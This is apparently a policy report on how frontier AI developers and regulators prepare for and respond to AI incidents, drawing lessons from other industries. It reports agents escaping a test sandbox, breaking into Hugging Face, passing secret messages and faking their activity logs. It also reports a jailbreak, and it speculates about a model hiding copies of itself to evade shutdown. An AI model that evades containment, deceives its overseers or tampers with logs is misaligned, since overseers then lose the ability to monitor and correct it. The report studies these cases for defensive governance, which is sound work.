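More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. NIST published the results on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's list of future work suggests where the gaps are. It includes an update of NIST's general guidance, new resources for developers, monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities.

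Responsibilities are unclear because several companies may control parts of one system. Suppose a travel agency's booking agent, built on a frontier developer's model, starts buying tickets nobody ordered. The agency can disconnect its agent and refund the customers, but only the developer can find out whether the model is doing the same at other companies. The developer may not learn of the problem unless the agency reports it. The recommended practices published in October partly address this by including a channel for affected outsiders to send reports to developers.

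The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face breach, so its participants could not draw on that case. At the time, Raunak and Cihon described two planned lines of work, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The agencies have since added control incidents as a separate category, and these incidents may need different evidence and different people on call.

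Expert opinion on the value of this work is mixed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security. Incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The experts seem to have seen playbooks more as an inexpensive improvement than a decisive one.

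Three of the authors work for Irregular, which built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the real internet, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand the market for its services. Their examples are mainly about security testing, auditing and standards, so this conflict of interest probably affects the ranking of playbooks less. RAND, the research institute where other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

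The continuous information sharing that the Frontier Model Forum favours might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI discover earlier that they were investigating the same incident. But an exchange limited to the largest developers would have left out Hugging Face, which detected the attack first.

### Drills at AI developers and at other organisations

The October practices call for drills in detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies that only use AI need to rehearse different things than companies that build frontier models, so an exercise at one kind of company is weak evidence about the other kind.

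In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs tabletop exercises on AI failures. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. In slides promoting IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), its staff state that "few organizations are prepared" for AI failures. They mean organisations in general, most of which use models that someone else built.

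A bank with an AI assistant needs to practise switching it off, serving customers without it and contacting the supplier. A frontier developer has to find every running copy of a model, including those its researchers started for side experiments, and shut them all down without losing the records. A tabletop exercise will not reveal copies that staff have forgotten.

OpenAI found such a copy in July, six days after its staff had reported a complete shutdown. A developer could test for the same problem in a drill by having a harmless program imitate an escaping agent at three in the morning, without warning the staff on duty, and measuring how long they take to notice it and stop every copy.

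### What company frameworks commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established risk management, including practices in aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work or worked for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons.

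Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The study also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
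| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve most easily in governance, where they can copy each other and older industries without waiting for new research. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Preparing for unidentified risks is harder, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for them.

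The scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect how capable a company's response team is or whether it has rehearsed the plan. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they judged whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The benchmark comes largely from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a company that manages risk in another way could lose marks. The percentages, such as Anthropic's 34 per cent, are useful for comparing documents but don't measure how safe a company is.

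They also don't measure incident response directly, since none of the four areas is devoted to it. Zhang and Kodama had already found that the core of such frameworks deals with prevention and monitoring. But several of the weaknesses would matter in an emergency. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it's often unclear who makes the final decision. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

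The study instead favours a pair of measurable thresholds. For example, a company might decide that if a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, its sandbox must withstand two weeks of attacks by outside experts. If the sandbox fails, testing stops. An outsider could check whether the company had kept this promise, which is impossible with a promise to consider pausing if the risk becomes severe. The thresholds might still be wrong, as the FAA's estimate of pilot errors was, but people could argue about them before an accident.

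Several companies also judge their risks relative to their competitors'. A company might then relax a safeguard because a rival had released a similar model without it, and the rival could later cite that decision to relax another. The danger could grow a great deal through steps that each add little to it.

The study found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. It also accepts that low scores may be natural for a young industry and that loose wording can be practical when the technology is uncertain. Its scores describe the 2025 texts, and companies have since changed their preparations, as OpenAI did with its response plan after the Hugging Face breach.

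### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The commitment was voluntary, so Anthropic was able to remove it by revising its own policy, whereas an airline cannot cancel an airworthiness directive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

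Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was preventive and not part of an incident response. The delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But customers and regulators cannot predict the next pause, and Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and the delay does not bind its competitors. Still, the estimate does not measure how much safer Anthropic could become in six weeks.

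## What laws and bills ask of frontier AI developers

No law dictated Anthropic's decision to delay its next model or its earlier decision to drop its promise to pause. But laws now require some preparation. California's law on frontier AI has been in force since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect a year later, Illinois has a similar one, and the European Union has its own rules. A law can require a company to have a response plan, report incidents or correct their causes. These laws deal mostly with reporting and hardly at all with correction.

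### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". The law does not specify what triggers a response, who may stop a model or how often staff must rehearse, so a company could probably meet this requirement by writing a few paragraphs. By contrast, a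 US nuclear plant's emergency plan must meet sixteen standards, and the plant must hold an exercise every two years.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The state can sue a company that promises to shut down an escaping agent within ten minutes and then takes an hour, but it has almost nothing to enforce if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a shutdown. A company can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

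Under SB 53, all frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Smaller developers that fail to report break the law, but only large developers can be fined under SB 53.

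SB 53 does not require a company to find the cause of an incident or remove it. Its closest requirement is that large developers set up a channel for employees who handle safety incidents to report serious dangers anonymously. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its directors each quarter. OpenAI's leaders might have learned through such a channel in the spring that agents were leaving each other messages on a package server. But the channel is meant for employees who believe that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken SB 53, and few people would have believed either about those messages.

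### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks.

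The main difference is that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that New York's duty applies once a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A company therefore cannot wait until it is certain. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and the legislature has to make them.

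Illinois's law, SB 315, defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two state laws, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An incident outside California's definition is therefore outside the definition in all three states.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, in the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following, as DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition:

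- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets fixed deadlines for what the Act requires "without undue delay". Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused.

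| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same as California | No minimum |
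| Response plan | A published framework that covers incident response | Same as California | Processes and staff for tracking and reporting serious incidents (Code) |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm (Code) |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
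| Correcting causes | No duty beyond what the company's framework promises | Same as California | The company reports possible corrective measures, with a root cause analysis (Code) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million. California's $1 million fine would be about 0.01% of that revenue, so the state's law relies more on publicity and the threat of a lawsuit than on the fine.

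The EU also comes closest to requiring companies to fix the root causes of incidents. After a provider reports a root cause, the European Commission can tell it to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. The American state laws give regulators a report but no comparable power to act on it.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

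1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

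The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether any of its conditions had been met. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

More evidence came out in late August. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to study the agents' behaviour, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs that the developer relies on meets almost any definition of deception.

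Sources also disagree on whether SB 53's exception for tests applied. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought that the breach arguably fell outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

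The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the harm from a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths. One could argue that the legislature was worried about agents that jointly attack another company and hide their tracks, since it named AI hacking and loss of control as sources of catastrophic risk. But a company has to decide whether the condition is met before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce that sort of information, so the law should not require a company to have it first.

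Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not explain why the deception category did not apply. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits that category and describes the law as covering death, injury and damage above $1 billion. Snow's answer was easier to defend then than it is now, because he spoke two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings.

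A report under SB 53 would have added little in July, because OpenAI announced the breach two days after its monitoring tool raised the alarm and disclosed more than the law requires. A wider law could have made a difference if it had covered the earlier warnings, for example by requiring companies to report any agent that tried to escape its sandbox. The reporting period would then have begun with OpenAI's alert of 27 June. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents reached Hugging Face, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. Even the earlier report would not have obliged anyone to stop the test.

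This is awkward for SB 53, whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. The report regards the law as a critical first step but recommends that California ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law that month, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

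*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major developer faces the same problem. The court has not ruled on the allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, the public knows about only a small part of what happened, and SB 53 has done little to change that.

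### Why Europe could require a report

The same breach was reportable in the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). OpenAI told the European AI Office about it. The EU's definition is easier to meet because serious harm to property is enough, without proof of deception or a risk of mass death. The Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The Commission could not fine anyone in July because its power to do so began on 2 August.

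Herbosch and Bastians warn that future incidents may not be reportable. This is probably because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Politico, quoted in the Assembly's background paper, reported that one of the two models in the breach was already public. If an unreleased model had acted alone, its developer could have argued that the Act did not apply.

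The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But according to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the rule applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. A regulator could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet, while the developer could reply that it never planned a real-world test. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved an internal research model, so it may already be an example of this problem.

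An exemption for unreleased models covers the stage when most of the 2026 incidents happened. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have begun to discuss whether to amend the Act.

### China's emergency response system

China includes AI in the emergency response system it uses for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides this work into prevention, warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the government revised the national emergency response plan and added AI security to the risks the plan covers. Local officials normally respond to an emergency first, and higher levels of government take over as it becomes more severe.

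This approach gives officials a chain of command and legal powers before an AI incident happens, while lawmakers in the United States are still debating who should have the power to order a shutdown. But a plan for governments does not specify when an engineer at an AI company should stop a test. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues compared the Chinese system with company safety frameworks in 2025 and found that China was still developing detailed measures for preventing and detecting AI emergencies. They suggested that China could adapt the companies' frameworks for prevention and detection.

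*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53. China's mandate and a place in its national plan are still weak evidence of readiness, as was the approval of BP's spill plan.

### What the US government can demand now

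The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, listed the rules that might apply as of mid-September:

- A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
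- All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about the safety of its products.

An agent that behaves alarmingly in a test may not trigger any of these rules if it leaks no personal data and costs customers and investors nothing.

In October, the White House task force demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents. This demand is much broader than the state laws because it applies even without deaths, injuries or deception. But a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and Congress had not passed a general reporting law that would allow a fine.

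The government can also use export controls to put pressure on companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

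The export controls worked as a shutdown order, although Congress had not created a specific power to issue one. They affected far more people than intended because Anthropic lacked a tool for restricting only some users. A company that prepared such tools in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, could obey a narrow order without cutting off its other customers.

### Federal bills that are not law

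None of the federal proposals described here had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next Congress would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs. It would also decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts. Officials could therefore choose a broader definition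 than California's or one just as narrow.

On 23 July Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the "kill switch" bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A company without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day.

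Senators are considering a different approach, which would require companies to show that they have taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Merken and Scarcella report that one proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce ask for evidence of those steps. Such a duty could cover the causes of incidents as well as how they are reported, because a company that left a known fault in place would struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable.

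The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is also pending, as is a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, the only American laws written specifically for frontier AI incidents would stop applying. To avoid duplication without preemption, SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A company that meets the federal standard then complies with the state's reporting rules too.

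### California's recommendations of November 2026

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch and annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the later SB 53 left out both requirements. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would bring back much of what he had rejected, but the legislature would have to pass them.

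According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and release. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

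Some provisions for outside checks are already law. California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

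### Who could order a shutdown

Both the kill switch bill and California's recommendations would let officials order a company to stop a model. Neither is law.

| | Federal kill switch bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Department of Homeland Security | The state |
| On what grounds | Certain emergencies, including loss of control, under rules that CISA would write | An emergency |
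| Proof that the shutdown works | Roll Call mentions no test | Companies' containment protocols would have to be "verified" |

Neither proposal yet gives enough detail on the grounds for an order. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes California's version as covering systems that officials "deem dangerous", which leaves much to their judgement. The FAA had that kind of discretion over the 737 MAX and took three days to ground it after the second crash. Officials would also depend on the company for their evidence. If they had received a report in SB 53's format on 27 June, they would have known that an agent had scanned OpenAI's network, but probably not whether to shut anything down.

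Testing the switch matters just as much. On 23 July, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI's staff reported a shutdown as complete when it had missed one version of a research model. OpenAI could still have complied that day with a law that required only that a switch exist. California's word "verified" is more promising, but its value depends on whether an outsider must watch the company shut down every copy or only read the procedure.

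Neither power would affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open-source models are already freely available and that many come from other countries.

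## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

Frontier AI developers are limited in what they can borrow from older industries because the technologies differ. For example, a regulator can ground every aircraft of one type but can't withdraw every downloaded copy of an AI model. Many of the failures in those industries were human errors, though, and could have happened in any organisation where tired staff were working to a deadline.

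### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each case. The nuclear row describes US rules, and the other rows describe what happened.

| Case | Trigger | Authority | Rehearsed | Standing ready | Who checks the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux City, 1989 | The crew's call for help, 40 minutes before the crash | Emergency services, which declared a crash while the aircraft was still flying | A similar crash, less than two years before | Ambulances from over 28 agencies, and a fire truck with a faulty hose | The NTSB recommends, the FAA can order |
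| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | None fixed in advance for grounding | The FAA | Nothing new, since the directive required no training | Cutoff switches, but no corrected software | The FAA |
| US nuclear plants | Instrument readings | The shift manager declares, and state or local officials order evacuation | The whole response, every two years | Portable pumps and generators | NRC inspectors, who missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse |
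| Philips, 2010–21 | No fixed number of complaints | Senior managers | No known drill | Too few replacement machines | Philips, then the FDA and independent experts |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The blowout | Someone BP had to name in its plan | A tanker spill | Skimmers, but no cap | BSEE, which has since watched companies install caps |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | No rule that made OpenAI stop after its June alert | On-call staff, who saw no need to stop | No full shutdown that a developer has described | Monitoring tools, and a shutdown that missed one model | The developers and investigators they chose |

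In nearly every case, somebody already knew about the weakness. Air Force staff had found the faulty hose, Philips's supplier had warned about the foam, and oil companies knew they were poorly equipped for a deepwater blowout. OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving each other messages. These organisations lacked a rule requiring them to act on what they knew. Anthropic's break-ins are an exception, because nobody at the company seems to have realised that the test machines could reach the internet.

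This pattern is partly due to hindsight. Investigators look for warnings after an accident and usually find some, but they don't review the warnings that no accident followed. A company therefore can't learn from these cases what share of its alerts should lead to a shutdown.

Acting before anyone was certain also helped. Sioux City's early alert brought ambulances to the airport in time, while the FAA, Philips and OpenAI waited for stronger evidence and lost weeks or years. At Fukushima, however, the hurried evacuation killed hospital patients whom the radiation would probably not have harmed. Early action is usually wise when it does little harm and is reversible, as when a company pauses an internal test.

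Rehearsal only partly explains how well organizations responded. It mattered at Sioux City, where people had minutes to act, but Philips had 11 years and needed to make a decision more than it needed to practice. Outside oversight doesn't guarantee readiness either, since every older industry in the table had a regulator. BSEE's engineers later watched a cap being placed on a wellhead, which is a much better test of readiness than the MMS's check of BP's calculations.

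### How AI differs

Researchers often look to nuclear technology for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Most of the topics they cover are international, such as arms races and treaties, but a newer group of works deals with domestic safety. These newer works are fairly optimistic and recommend that developers decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and which events they will report.

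The same literature lists reasons for caution: software is intangible, AI develops quickly, private companies lead the work, and there is no agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weak reason to copy any particular rule. Some of these limits also matter more for treaties than for emergency plans. For example, a company should be able to count its own models even though a foreign inspector would struggle to do so.

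Five differences matter most for incident response. The first is that engineers know much more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how AI models fail. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) compares AI with pandemics. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19. Older industries have had surprises too, such as a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics. After Fukushima, US nuclear plants bought pumps and generators that help whatever caused the emergency. An AI developer can likewise build a way to cut off any agent, even when no one yet understands why it misbehaved.

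Because models can be copied, developers can't recall them once people download them, but copying also makes other problems easier to solve. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it for all its customers at once. Philips, by contrast, was still repairing ventilators after almost five years. Copying also helps investigators, because Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 incident with the same model, whereas the NTSB had to put other pilots in a simulator.

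The speed of AI agents could become a serious problem for incident response. An agent that takes one action a second would take 2,700 actions in the 45 minutes that US nuclear rules allow between an instrument reading and a public warning. The incidents of 2026 were slower, and companies fell behind far more because they failed to notice a problem or decide what to do than because events moved too fast.

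When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, the resulting emergency happens away from the developer. In tests by the US Government Accountability Office, four major chatbots produced plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid (Carey, 2026, *GAO*). A developer can close the account of someone who asks for such a plan, but that person may already have a copy. The response then falls to police and ambulance crews, who may not know that AI was involved.

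Finally, unlike an oil well, an AI agent may work against containment. It can do so without wanting freedom, as OpenAI's agents did when they were only looking for the answers to a test.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an adversarial case, shutting down the network may stop the system only temporarily. The system might have hidden pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, with a program that restarts it when the news reports that the emergency is over. Responders would therefore have to remove the threat before restoring the network. This example is speculative, and the paper deals only with catastrophes far worse than anything in 2026.

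### Practices that carry over nearly unchanged

Practices that guard against human failings carry over best, because AI companies also have busy managers and people on call at night.

| Practice | In older industries | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | Airlines must keep wreckage and recorders for the NTSB | Copy logs continuously to a system that agents cannot alter |
| Authority on the spot | A nuclear shift manager can declare an emergency | The engineer on duty can stop any test |
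| Full-scale drills | Oil companies lower a real cap onto a test wellhead | Staff shut down every copy of a model and time it |
| Adding up small faults | Device makers track the rate of complaints | One team sees the alerts from all tests |
| Confidential reporting | Pilots report mistakes to NASA | Researchers report near misses without risking their jobs |

Preserving evidence needs the most care because AI agents, unlike wreckage, can alter the record of what they did. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. A developer should therefore also record agents' actions somewhere the agents cannot tamper with, such as the gateway to the internet, and compare those records with the agents' own.

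Somani and colleagues recommend that developers regularly run exercises to test how they escalate a problem. The usefulness of an exercise depends on the scenario it rehearses. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI companies are running war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Companies have reason to prepare for public anger, but such an exercise would not show whether engineers can find every running copy of a model.

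### Practices that need redesign

Emergency classes need new triggers for AI, because no instrument measures how dangerous an agent has become. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These might give early warning, but they require judgement in a way that a reactor's temperature reading does not. For example, a monitor has to decide whether an agent's false statement was a lie or a mistake.

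A developer could avoid some of that judgement by copying the way nuclear plants count failed barriers. In a hypothetical scheme, the three barriers are the sandbox, the monitoring and the shutdown switch:

1. If one barrier fails, the engineer on duty stops the test.
2. If two fail or come under threat, the company stops every copy of the model.
3. If all three fail, it calls for outside help.

Under this scheme, OpenAI would have stopped the test in late May, when its staff saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. It would have stopped every copy by 19 July, when agents read the monitoring tool's secrets. The scheme's weakness is that its barriers depend on each other. Melting the fuel tubes doesn't give a reactor core information about the containment building, but an agent that steals an administrator's password may be able to disable both the monitoring and the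 switch.

Automatic shutdown also needs adapting. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers modelled on the rules that halt stock trading during a crash and the systems that rapidly shut down reactors. They would act without waiting for a person and allow a quick restart. If the breaker is damaged, the system should disconnect by default. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher instead proposes escalating steps, from isolating one system to shutting down networks. Someone senior would authorise each step and keep it in place until responders had verified that relaxing it was safe.

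The two approaches are hard to separate at the start of an incident, when nobody knows whether an agent is malfunctioning or resisting. During a test, a developer can reasonably start with a circuit breaker in either case. The paper expresses much more caution about automatic shutdowns for power grids and other essential services, where a false alarm could itself cause a disaster.

Corrective action also needs redesign, but because faults in AI models can be harder to isolate. Mechanics could replace the Sioux City truck's hose and know that they had removed the fault. Anthropic found no single root cause in its models' training, and retraining a model may change other behaviour too. The FDA's change control plan for medical AI is the closest equivalent, although developers of general-purpose models would have to keep changing the tests.

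### Practices with no clear counterpart

Officials can draw a ten-mile circle around a reactor because radiation doses generally fall with distance. Distance doesn't limit what an agent on the internet can reach, so a developer could instead keep a list of organisations that an escaped agent would probably use or attack, such as cloud providers, code-sharing sites and software registries, with a phone number for each that someone answers at night. Such a list would have saved time in contacting Hugging Face, but it would not have included a Philadelphia police tip line, because nobody would have predicted the need for it.

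Product recalls have no real counterpart either once people have downloaded a model's weights.

It may also be impossible to declare a serious AI emergency over. Engineers can measure whether oil is still coming out of a well, but they can't prove that no hidden copy of an agent remains on somebody else's computer. Gruetzemacher notes that replacing the entire network and its computers would make this close to certain, but considers such a replacement unlikely unless the damage was already enormous.

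### The rule for pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are closer in scale to AI developers than nuclear plants or airports are. A small team works with something that can multiply, could be stolen and carried out of the building, and may do harm far away. *Incident response*, section 73.14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies to US laboratories that must register because they hold "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a federal list.

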